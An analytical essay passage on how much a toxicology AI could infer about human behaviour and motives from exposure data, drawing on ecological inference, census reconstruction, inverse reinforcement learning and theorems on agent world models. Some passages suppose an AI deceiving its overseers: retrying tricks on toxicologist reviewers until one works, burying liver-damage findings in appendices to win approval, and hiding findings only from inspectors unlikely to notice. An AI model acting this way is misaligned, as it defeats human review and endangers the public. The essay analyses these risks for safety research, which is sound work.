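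Toxicologists have good reason to use statistics on inattention. A safety label protects only people who read it, so a regulator who assumes that everyone does will approve products that hurt people.

Data on how people respond to warnings are just as necessary. When the manufacturer's new label cuts the share of users who keep their windows closed from four in ten to three in ten, the average concentration across users falls by about a fifth, from 920 to 740 milligrams per cubic meter. A regulator would want to know that before deciding whether to ban the product. A manufacturer that would prefer customers not to think about the risk to their livers can use the same figure to estimate the effect of moving the warning to the back.

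Chukwu and colleagues mention the debate over whether drugs that prevent HIV have led some men to take more risks, and so to catch more of the infections that the drugs don't stop. A syphilis forecast that ignored such a change could be badly off. The EPA's database also contains a small amount of data on how people respond to changing conditions. It includes 2,907 diary-days of children aged 2 to 12 in 35 American cities with bad air. These were recorded on days with high and low ozone for a study of whether children spend less time outdoors when the air is worse. This observational comparison shows how families respond to pollution and to any warnings that came with it.

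Other inputs can also contain response data that is easy to miss. A file of phone movements before and after a lockdown looks like a plain contact schedule, but combined with the date of the order, it also shows how much people change their movements when a government tells them to.

### Which of these count as human models

"No human models" could mean withholding from an AI any information about behavior, a model of how people judge, or a model good enough to steer them. Which exposure and epidemiological data would be withheld depends greatly on the reading.

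| What the AI has | Information reading | Judgment reading | Steering reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates and averages | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Diaries | Counts | Doesn't count | Hardly |
| Behavior on a schedule | Counts | Doesn't count | Only if it shows the effect of orders |
| Feedback rules | Counts | Doesn't count | Hardly |
| Simulated needs (ABMHAP) | Counts | Counts, crudely | Doesn't count |
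| Simulated beliefs and fears | Counts | Counts | Only with measured effects |
| Statistics on inattention and misjudgment | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Response data | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |

The information reading excludes everything, including the table of how long Californian children sleep. A few of the other entries are debatable. The judgment reading excludes ABMHAP because the model has a procedure for choosing between wants, but Yudkowsky's proposal allows some simple models of minds and could well permit one this crude. Diaries might help someone choose a good hour to phone people. A feedback rule does contain a response, but the only way to use it on people is to change how many of them are ill.

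The judgment and steering readings disagree about response data, such as a spreadsheet of which warnings changed what people did. A developer who followed the judgment reading would keep the spreadsheet, because it contains no theory of people, but remove ABMHAP's hungry worker, even though it is no use to a manipulator. A developer who followed the steering reading would remove the spreadsheet and keep the worker. The toxicology AI could then still estimate the dose from a solvent, since that takes only rates and diaries. It would have trouble only if the regulator asked whether a better label would make the solvent safe to sell, because that depends on how people respond to warnings.

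## What group data reveal about individuals

The rates and averages available to a toxicology AI describe what groups of people do. Statisticians call inferring individual behavior from such data ecological inference, because the groups are usually the residents of an area. Researchers who study voting face this problem constantly, because officials report votes by precinct and the ballot is secret.

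*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed how misleading it can be to draw conclusions about individuals from group data. Robinson used literacy figures from the 1930 US census. Across the country's nine regions, the share of residents who were Black and the share who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation between the same two traits was 0.773 across the 48 states, but only 0.203 across individuals.

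For immigrants, the regional and individual correlations had opposite signs. Regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619), presumably because immigrants had settled where most people could read. But about 10 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of the native-born, and the correlation across individuals was 0.118.

Robinson also worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related. If differences between areas make up the same share s of the variation in both traits, the formula comes down to

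r = s × e + (1 − s) × w

where r is the correlation across individuals, e the correlation between areas and w the average correlation within them. With s at 5 percent, even a perfect correlation between areas adds only 0.05 to r. Nearly everything depends on w, and area totals don't show it.

### What the totals rule out

Group data can still exclude some possibilities. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, describe a method that Duncan and Davis published in 1953, which needs no assumptions about how people behave. Say that a share x of a district uses a solvent and a share y falls ill. Let u be the share of users who fall ill and n the share of non-users who do. Everyone is one or the other, so

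y = xu + (1 − x)n

This is one equation with two unknowns. Solving it for u gives

u = (y − (1 − x)n) / x

Nobody knows n, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. If no non-users are ill, u takes its highest value, y / x. If all of them are ill, u takes its lowest value, (y − 1 + x) / x. Since u is itself a share, it can't go below 0 or above 1 either, and so

max(0, (y − 1 + x) / x) ≤ u ≤ min(1, y / x)

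If 30 percent of the district use the solvent and 20 percent fall ill, the share of users who fall ill can be anything from 0 to 67 percent, so the figures would fit either a harmless solvent or a very harmful one. If 90 percent use it and 80 percent fall ill, the share must lie between 78 and 89 percent, and the AI can calculate that range without any individual-level records.

The bounds are tight for a group that makes up most of the population. Duncan and Davis used figures for 409,853 working women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 33,674 were in domestic service and 27,601 were not white. Those totals alone show that between 1.6 and 8.8 percent of the white women were in domestic service, but for nonwhite women the range was 0 to 100 percent. Cho and Manski note that adding more districts doesn't remove the problem, because each new district adds one equation and two unknowns.

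Outside knowledge can narrow the range. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) derives sharper bounds for cases where researchers know only the direction of certain relationships. Suppose the AI knows from animal toxicology studies, without using any model of people, that solvent users are at least as likely to fall ill as their neighbors. Then u can't be lower than the rate for the whole district, and the range in the first example shrinks from 0–67 percent to 20–67 percent.

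### Getting from a range to a single figure

Analysts who want a single estimate have to assume more. The simplest assumption is that members of a group behave the same way on average wherever they live. An analyst can then fit a line to the district figures and extend it to an imaginary district where everyone belongs to that group.

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give an example of the error that results when the assumption is false. George Wallace, who ran for president as a segregationist in 1968, did better in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations, so the line would suggest that Black voters favored him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3 percent of Black voters said they had voted for him. His support came from white voters, and in North Carolina it was strongest among those in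 counties with more Black residents.

Comparing only districts that are alike in relevant ways, such as income or region, can fix this, but the analyst has to know what is relevant. Observers in 1968 could dismiss the North Carolina pattern because they understood why newly enfranchised Black voters wouldn't back a segregationist. An AI with no model of people would have trouble making that correction, so withholding human models may make it worse at ecological inference too, at least where the right comparison depends on people's motives.

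Human experts aren't especially good at inferring individual behavior from group data either. Kuriwaki and McCartan tried established and new methods on election data whose true answers they knew. All the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote and to underestimate how many people vote for different parties on the same ballot. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends that analysts routinely check how much their estimates would change if the assumptions were somewhat wrong.

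### One person on different days

Diaries raise a similar problem about time. If people in a study use solvent on 30 percent of the recorded days, everyone may be using it on 30 percent of days, or 30 percent of people may be using it every day and getting the entire dose while the rest never use it.

Single-day diaries, like most of those in the EPA's database, fit both explanations equally well. A second day from each person would help to distinguish them. If everyone has the same 30 percent chance of using solvent on any day, and one day doesn't affect the next, 9 percent of people will report using it on both days (0.3 × 0.3). If 30 percent of people use it daily and the rest never do, 30 percent will report it on both days.

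Wu and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in their Californian diaries comes from lasting differences between people. This share would be 0 if everyone had the same habit and 1 if nobody ever departed from their own, and real habits mostly fall in between. Parents visited a food store on 15 percent of days and an office building on 19 percent, so the two look similar in a table of rates. But among participants of all ages, the share for whether someone went on a given day was 0.14 for food stores and 0.41 for offices. Most people buy groceries now and then, whereas going to an office depends much more on who someone is.

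The relationship between two behaviors across a group can also differ from the relationship within one person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. A manager who applied the group data to individuals would wrongly expect typists to make fewer mistakes by speeding up.

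The psychologist Peter Molenaar traced the problem to ergodic theory, the mathematics of when averages over time match averages over a population. His argument appeared in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates the two conditions under which patterns across people carry over to individuals, for processes that follow a normal distribution:

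- The process is stable over time, with no trends or cycles.
- Every person follows the same model.

Someone who gets a headache from solvent and opens the window the next time they use it breaks the first condition. A neighbor with no sense of smell may break the second.

Fisher and colleagues compared statistics across people with statistics within individuals over time, using six sets of repeated measurements, mostly of mood. Averages agreed for 14 of 15 variables, while average correlations agreed in four of nine comparisons. In one sample of 78 people, more than half of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure was 0.75 across people but averaged 0.47 within a person over time.

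They also found that correlations varied two to four times as much between people as between snapshots of the group, averaging 2.84 times. This difference is less striking than it sounds, because the snapshots covered much the same people at different moments and so could hardly have differed as much as the people did.

Sometimes a relationship found across people reverses within individuals, as it does for typing. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of more than 4,000 young people doing a task in which they pressed buttons and occasionally had to stop themselves. In parts of the brain, the link between activity and reaction time across people was the opposite of the link within individuals. The two analyses measured brain activity somewhat differently, which may explain some of the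 contrast.

Data about mental states have the same limitation. *Beyond the cross‐section*, a review of why people don't do what they intend, criticizes the field for drawing conclusions about how each person's intentions work from comparisons between people. For example, a survey might show that worried people open more windows, but that wouldn't mean that making a particular person worry would lead them to open one.

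In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried (2019) reply to Fisher and colleagues that researchers can often generalize from groups to individuals by accounting for how people differ. Random assignment does this by design. If a manufacturer gives a new label to a random half of its customers, the difference between the halves estimates the label's effect on the average customer, as long as the effect is stable over time.

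Even then, the trial doesn't show whom the label affected. If the share of closed windows falls from 40 to 30 percent, the simplest explanation is that 10 percent of customers started opening a window, but it could also mean that 40 percent started and 30 percent stopped.

### How little a table says about one person

Garrabrant's suggested measure, mutual information, puts a number on this. Say that 30 percent of home users handle solvent without gloves. For a user about whom the AI knows nothing else, the uncertainty is

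H = −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits

A table then splits users into two equal groups by age, with 20 percent of the older half and 40 percent of the younger half going without gloves. The same formula gives 0.72 bits for an older user and 0.97 for a younger one, or about 0.85 on average. Knowing a user's group removes roughly 0.035 bits on average, or 4 percent of the uncertainty, but it makes the AI less certain about younger users.

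The table doesn't improve the AI's best guess. With or without it, the AI should guess that everyone in both groups wears gloves, and it will be wrong about 30 percent of users.

More tables would reduce the uncertainty slowly. If each one gave separate evidence of the same strength, the AI would need more than 25 of them to remove it all. A single individual-level record can remove it at once. For example, if three in ten users never wear gloves and the rest always do, one day from someone's diary shows which group that person belongs to.

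### When tables add up to a record

However, a large enough collection of tables can reveal the individual-level records behind them. Suppose one table shows that five of the twelve households on a street keep their windows shut when using solvent, and another shows that four of the eleven with gas heating do. The twelfth household, the only one that heats with oil, must then keep its windows shut.

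In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about totals in a database can reconstruct nearly all of its records.

The US Census Bureau later tried it on its own tables. The 2010 census counted about 309 million people, and the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them, or nearly 500 per person. Many described a single census block, which can have just one resident. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct records that gave each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, they could confirm from the published tables alone that every record matched the Bureau's confidential file, with ages sorted into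 38 bands. (The Bureau had already swapped some households between places in that file to protect them.)

One criticism of this result is that the method does no better than guessing. Someone who assigned everyone the most common race on their block would often be right, so Abowd and colleagues looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, for whom that guess always fails. In the blocks they had reconstructed perfectly, they inferred the census answers of 3.4 million such people with 95 percent accuracy.

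*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) objects that most of the reconstruction amounts to looking up tables and doing simple arithmetic. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) takes the danger seriously but concedes that reconstruction alone doesn't identify anyone, because an attacker still has to match the records to names.

These arguments are about privacy and matter less for a domain-restricted AI. If simple arithmetic is enough, even a fairly limited system could reconstruct individual records from tables. A developer who withheld diaries but supplied any number of detailed tables might supply the diaries as well.

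A national figure for closed windows carries no such risk. Reconstruction needs many exact figures about small groups, so developers can prevent it by publishing only coarse tables or adding random noise. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 census, for which the Bureau added calibrated noise, withstands such attacks.

Reconstruction also recovers only what someone recorded. The census tables don't record whether residents trust warning labels, so an AI can't reconstruct that from them. If tables from an opinion survey showed in enough detail who thinks a solvent with a faint smell is safe, an AI could recover each respondent's answer, but not the reasoning behind it.

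### Whether manipulation needs individual detail

An AI may not need information about any particular person to manipulate many people. If moving the liver warning to line five of a solvent's label persuaded 5 percent of ten million shoppers to buy a product they would otherwise have left on the shelf, it would change the decisions of 500,000 people. The AI would not be able to identify them, and the label's effect would not depend on its doing so.

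Even the weak table about gloves becomes useful on this scale. Suppose a misleading advertisement works only on people who don't wear gloves, and the seller can afford to show it to 500,000 out of a million users. Choosing users at random would reach 150,000 people who don't wear gloves. Choosing the younger half would reach 200,000, a third more, although the table doesn't improve the AI's best guess about whether any one user wears gloves.

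Facts about what works on average may also be more dependable than facts about what works on whom. Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn’t Fit All* cites an analysis of four large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the main effects held up, but only one in five interactions did. (An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as the kind of person involved.)

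Details about individuals matter more when an AI has to deceive a few specific people, such as the toxicologists who check its reports. A trick that works on 5 percent of toxicologists has about a one in three million chance of fooling five who judge independently, and any reviewer who sees through it can raise the alarm. An AI that knew those five people well could have a much better chance of fooling them all.

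The AI could also improve its odds by trying again. If it tried a new trick each week with the same one in 20 chance of fooling a single reviewer, and nobody noticed the failures, it would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once within 14 weeks.

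## What behavior reveals about motives and about responses to change

Even a complete record of what someone does does not establish why they do it. The reasons hardly matter for estimating a dose, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to change people's behavior, whether to protect or exploit them.

### One removal rate, three explanations

Suppose workers at a solvent factory take off their respirators on 40 percent of shifts. If a respirator stops 90 percent of the vapor, the average worker breathes in

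0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46

of what is in the air. The toxicology AI can calculate this without knowing why the respirators come off. The workers might find them uncomfortable, might not know that the vapor is harmful, or might have production targets they can't meet while wearing one. Say that dealing with the real cause would lower the removal rate to 15 percent, and that anything else would leave it where it was.

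| Why respirators come off | After lighter respirators | After hazard training | After lower targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Ignorance of the hazard | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Production pressure | 40% | 40% | 15% |

The right choice cuts the average dose by about half, to 0.24 of what is in the air, and the wrong one doesn't reduce it at all. A real factory would have a mix of these causes, but nobody could work out the mix from the 40 percent figure alone either.

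More data can distinguish between these explanations, because they imply different behavior under conditions that nobody has recorded yet. A trial of lighter respirators would test the discomfort explanation directly. Another ambiguity would remain even if the AI knew what every worker does under every possible condition.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from what they do. They treat behavior as the product of two things. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns those wants into a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation:

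p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the person's good sense and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can't learn anything more by watching them. Its task is to split π back into the planner p and the reward function R.

If a worker removes the respirator on every hot shift and wears it on every cool one, at least three combinations of planner and reward produce exactly this behavior.

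| Planner | Reward on hot shifts | Reward on cool shifts | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | Off 1, on 0 | Off 0, on 1 | Off when hot, on when cool |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | Off −1, on 0 | Off 0, on −1 | Off when hot, on when cool |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | Anything | Anything | Off when hot, on when cool |

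If the worker is rational, they want relief from the heat. If they are anti-rational, they take the respirator off even though they hate doing so, because they get every decision wrong. If they are indifferent, they could want anything at all, which proves that behavior alone puts no limit on R. Reversing both the planner and R also leaves behavior unchanged for any person, however muddled. If −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would have done with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

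When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that produces π can be used to reconstruct it, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The indifferent planner is little more than that description, and its reward can be zero everywhere, so this pair is about as short as possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few characters to the program, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite have nearly the same length.

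Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to include many details of human error. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they call it a conjecture. But if the sensible account turned out to be short, its mirror image would be short too.

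An AI that tried to serve people based on their behavior could do very badly. Whatever it did, their behavior would be consistent with some reward function under which the result was at least half as bad as the worst the AI could have done.

### Assumptions that make motives recoverable

People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A common one in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. If v is the value that a worker places on an option, the usual formula is

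P(off) = e^v(off) / (e^v(off) + e^v(on))

With P(off) at 0.4, v(off) − v(on) is ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, so the workers slightly prefer to keep the respirator on. This number combines comfort, fear of the vapor and pressure to meet the production target, so it still doesn't show which of the three changes in the factory would work. If the workers don't know about the hazard, the number may not reflect what they want.

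Longer sequences of choices give more information. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an observer who assumes noisy rationality and knows how actions change the situation and how much people discount the future. This observer can infer the reward from behavior except for a "state-dependent potential", roughly a bonus that people gain on entering a situation and lose on leaving it, so that it never affects a choice.

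Assuming that people are roughly rational can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Travelers are presumably trying to reach their destinations, so the assumption does little harm in this case, though it would do more with gamblers.

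Researchers can also start from cases where they know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a study that used the knowledge that drivers don't want to hit obstacles to estimate their skill. It is harder to learn how people plan from such cases and then apply that to people whose wants are unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one attempt to learn how people plan and what they want in separate steps ran into significant practical problems.

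Another way to identify motives might be to examine how the decision-maker reaches a choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants his money and thinks she will win, or she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident manner, provided the variables meant what their names suggest.

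Weaker assumptions can still narrow the possibilities. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the reverse problem of how well people can predict an AI by watching it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and is right about how each affects its usual patients. They want to know which it would choose for patients on a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, so the advantage the AI sees in one treatment over the other could be anything from −1 to 1. The observed data narrow the range to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the AI might still favor either treatment. These bounds resemble the ones Duncan and Davis derived for group data. They don't depend on how the AI works inside, so they should also apply to people, at least to those who do what they think is best.

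### Learning about minds by interfering

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can tell a biased person from an unbiased one. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results, while the AI sees only the choices. For example, a worker trying out different respirators might forget half of the comfortable shifts, so that a respirator that is comfortable on 80 percent of shifts seems comfortable on 40 percent. This worker would choose exactly as someone with a perfect memory would if every respirator were comfortable half as often. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can tell these two workers apart better than guessing.

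Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to expose if the AI is allowed to interfere. The AI can make the user's trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. The test wouldn't expose the forgetful worker, who notices every failure just as an unbiased worker would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an AI could detect confirmation bias without interfering.

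This complicates the judgment reading of "no human models", under which developers would withhold cognitive models but could supply response data. A record of how people reacted to a run of bad results contains no theory of confirmation bias, but an AI with a few candidate theories could use it to choose among them. Similarly, the results of all three respirator trials would give an AI good evidence about why the workers take their respirators off.

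### Association and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between observing that something is true and making it true. P(off | trained) is the removal rate among workers who happen to have had hazard training. It can differ a lot from P(off | do(training)), the rate that would result if someone trained all the workers.

Suppose half of a company's workers are at calm sites and half at rushed ones. The calm sites have trained 80 percent of their workers, who remove respirators on 20 percent of shifts whether or not they have had the training. The rushed sites have found time to train only 20 percent, and everyone there removes them on 60 percent of shifts. The company's overall rate is 40 percent. Among trained workers it is

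(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 28 percent

and among untrained workers, by the same calculation, 52 percent. Training looks very effective, but training everyone would leave the overall rate at 40 percent, because the training does nothing.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that purely observational data, however plentiful, are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. Answering the remaining questions requires an experiment or outside knowledge of what causes what. An AI with no model of people might not suspect that a rushed manager both skips the training and discourages respirators.

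A randomized trial measures P(off | do(training)) directly but, like the trial of the solvent label, doesn't show which workers the training affected. That depends on what each worker would have done otherwise. Pearl puts such counterfactual questions on a third level, above association and intervention.

### When a regularity fails

A causal relationship can fail once someone relies on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument, now known as the Lucas critique, against the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Economists had estimated the equations from data recorded under earlier policies, when people were acting on what they expected from those policies. A new policy would change what people expected, so the old equations would no longer describe how they behaved.

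Suppose a factory's vapor alarm sounds about once a month, nearly always because of a real leak, and 95 percent of workers then put on their respirators. A manager might decide to sound it every morning to keep 95 percent of workers in respirators all day. This would probably work for only about a week, because workers would learn that the alarm no longer usually meant a leak.

Economists who want to predict the effects of new policies often model preferences, which they expect to be more stable than habits. Rawat and Rust contrast this structural approach with reduced-form models, which summarize behavior without explaining it. Reduced-form models can predict a policy's effect if similar policies have varied enough in the past. But Denmark's very high tax on new cars had hardly varied, so Gillingham and others estimated what Danish car buyers want and simulated how they would trade cars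 under other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

This approach assumes rationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this assumption can't come from the data. An AI without any model of what people want would have to stay close to policies that someone had already tried. That would limit a manipulator as well as a regulator, since a new way of manipulating people is also an untried policy.

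*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* illustrates how large the errors can be when a model treats changing behavior as constant. It compares a standard epidemic model, which has a fixed transmission rate, with three models in which transmission falls as daily deaths rise. It fits all four to COVID-19 deaths between March and July 2020 in 19 US states and the District of Columbia.

R₀ is the number of people that a typical case infects at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune. The standard model's estimate of R₀ was lower in all 20 places than that of the behavioral model used for the main comparison, by a median of 1.26 and at most 2.67. Yet its estimate of the total share of people infected was higher in all 20, by a median of 2.96 percentage points and by 7.87 points in Wisconsin.

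Both errors arise because people in the standard model never become more careful. In most places deaths rose quickly and then declined slowly. A single transmission rate has to fit both phases, so it comes out too low for the beginning. The modeled wave can also end only when the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

These figures are differences between models, since nobody knows the true values for 2020. But in simulated epidemics, where the true values were known, the standard model erred in the same two directions, and its errors grew as the simulated people became more cautious. The behavioral models also fitted the real data better in at least 18 of the 20 places.

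The problem arises even without a new policy, so this isn't a pure case of the Lucas critique. Each alternative model added only one parameter, for how strongly transmission responds to deaths. That parameter combines people who stayed home because they were afraid with those who did so because the governor told them to. Anyone deciding whether to lift the order would need to tell these two groups apart, just as the factory needs to tell discomfort from ignorance.

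### Influence without understanding

An AI can change what people do without solving any of these puzzles, because response data show the effect of an action directly. It could try lighter respirators at one factory, training at a second and lower targets at a third, and then recommend whatever worked. If the factories were similar enough, it would find the right answer without representing discomfort at all. Similarly, an AI could test different positions for the liver warning on a solvent label and find the most profitable one.

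Armstrong and Mindermann's own framework leads to the same conclusion. A policy π covers what a person does in every situation, including situations where someone deceives or pressures them. An AI that knew π could therefore look up how the person would respond to a misleading advertisement, even though it couldn't determine what the person wants.

To recognize the advertisement as manipulation, however, the AI would need to know what the person wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behavior serves that reward badly. This definition is very broad, since it also covers an AI that merely fails to correct someone's mistakes. It applies when an AI leads a buyer who wants a safe product to pick a toxic one because it has no smell. An AI that assumed people like whatever they buy would conclude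 that this buyer likes toxic solvent. So withholding knowledge of motives could leave an AI able to manipulate people but unable to notice that it was doing so. Developers who withheld that knowledge would have to watch for manipulation themselves.

The main weakness of response data is that they cover only a small part of π, since they record what happened when someone tried a few things on certain people at a certain time. An AI that planned something new would have to learn how people respond by trying it or by extrapolating from the data, and it would extrapolate better with a theory of why people respond as they do.

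### What capable agents have to learn

Withholding data about people may also conflict with what an AI has to learn to do its job. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their proof includes a way to extract these predictions from the agent's choices.

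Suppose an examiner asks an agent that can post warnings in a factory to choose between two goals. Both require it to post 100 warnings, but the first requires a worker to obey at most k of them and the second requires the worker to obey more than k. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches goals when k is around 60, it is acting as if the worker obeys about 60 percent of warnings.

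The theorem also limits how wrong the extracted probabilities can be. If P is the true probability of an outcome, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.6 and δ at 0.1, the extracted figure could be off by 23 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, but by only 7 points for goals of 101 steps. An agent that is good at long projects in a factory full of people must therefore contain fairly accurate information about how they respond, even if its developers meant to withhold it. An agent with no way to learn how people respond couldn't be good at those projects.

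The theorem doesn't apply to an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action, which Richens and colleagues prove can be optimal without any such model. They also assume that the agent can observe its environment completely and that the environment's rules stay the same. Workers get tired of warnings, so the model would have to include how many warnings each worker has already seen. Richens and colleagues point out that the predictions are present in the agent's policy, but this doesn't prove that the agent uses them to plan. The predictions also don't have to involve beliefs or desires, since a table of what people do after each action would be enough.

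Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem is about changed conditions instead of varied goals. If an agent makes good decisions after a large range of known changes to its environment, without retraining, it must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success, including causes it can't observe. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

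The theorem is relevant to exposure assessment because it covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as making a prediction. Suppose the toxicology AI only has to predict how often workers will remove their respirators, but its predictions must stay accurate after a heat wave, a new production target or a false rumor that the vapor is harmless. It would have to learn how heat, targets and rumors affect removal. If the rumor affects removal by changing what workers believe, and the AI must also predict removal accurately after other changes to those beliefs, its model would need something that corresponds to belief. An AI that only had to predict removal in normal weeks could rely on the 40 percent figure.

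This theorem does not cover steering people, because the agent's decision then affects the environment. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to extend it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up whose title refers to such an extension.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The agent has to do well only on average, can act partly at random, and might see only part of its environment. Nayebi stresses that the agent has to learn only the distinctions its tasks test. An AI tested entirely on chemistry needn't learn anything about people. This fits Shah's guess that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task.

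Nayebi also shows that, to predict well, such an agent must remember enough to distinguish situations that look the same now but whose histories make opposite outcomes likely. For example, if two workers wear identical respirators but only one has just heard the rumor, an AI that reliably predicts which of them will take the respirator off must have some internal record of the difference.

### What deception requires

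Deception works by giving someone a false belief, so it might seem to need a model of minds more than any other kind of influence does. Definitions of deception disagree on whether the deceiver must intend that belief. A separate question is what the deceiver must know to succeed.

An AI can conceal findings with very little information about inspectors, as the example of an AI that drifts into omitting awkward findings suggested. If 80 percent of inspectors overlook a finding of liver damage when it is in an appendix, an AI rewarded for approvals could learn in the same way to put it there. It would need to represent only what inspectors fail to notice, or even just which layout wins approval.

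Suppose that one inspector in ten has seen an early draft and always looks for the finding. Hiding it would fool 72 percent of inspectors overall (0.9 × 0.8) and alert everyone who had seen the draft. An AI that knew who those inspectors were could report the finding openly to them and hide it from the others. In simple cases like this, knowing what someone has seen is as useful as knowing what they believe. But an inspector may have misread the draft or heard about it from a colleague, and then what they have seen is a poor guide to what they believe. To keep deceiving people in such cases, the AI would have to track what each of them had concluded. Nayebi's argument about memory implies that anything that let it do so reliably would perform many of the functions of a representation of belief, even if its developers called it something else.

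The lying health ministry raises the same issue on a larger scale. To predict how people would react to a false case count, the epidemic model needed P, the prevalence that people believe in. But a ministry with years of records could leave out P and use the figure it announces, A, so that contacts fall to

1 / (1 + aA)

of normal. This works for as long as people believe the announcements. Once they see the hospitals filling up, P moves away from A, and a model fitted to years of honest figures would go on predicting that everyone believes the next one.

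## What AI models trained on behavioral records have learned

Researchers have trained models on records of what happened to people and what they chose, then tested what the models learned. The best-known of these models were all trained on individual-level records, which gave them far more information about people than a toxicology AI would get from rates and averages alone.

### Predicting the next diagnosis

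The model closest to a toxicology AI is Delphi-2M, which predicts disease. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which was trained on the medical histories of 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a British health study of about half a million volunteers. Each history gives the person's sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use, along with their diagnoses and the age at which each was first recorded.

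Delphi-2M is a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use to predict the next piece of text. Delphi-2M predicts which of 1,256 diagnoses a person will receive next, or whether they will die first, and how soon. It has 2.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very few for a transformer.

The model's average AUC is 0.76. AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk of a given diagnosis to someone about to receive it than to someone of the same sex and about the same age who is not. Random guessing would score 0.5. For predictions ten years ahead, the average falls to 0.70. The model predicts heart disease and dementia about as well as the usual risk scores do, but a single blood test predicts diabetes better.

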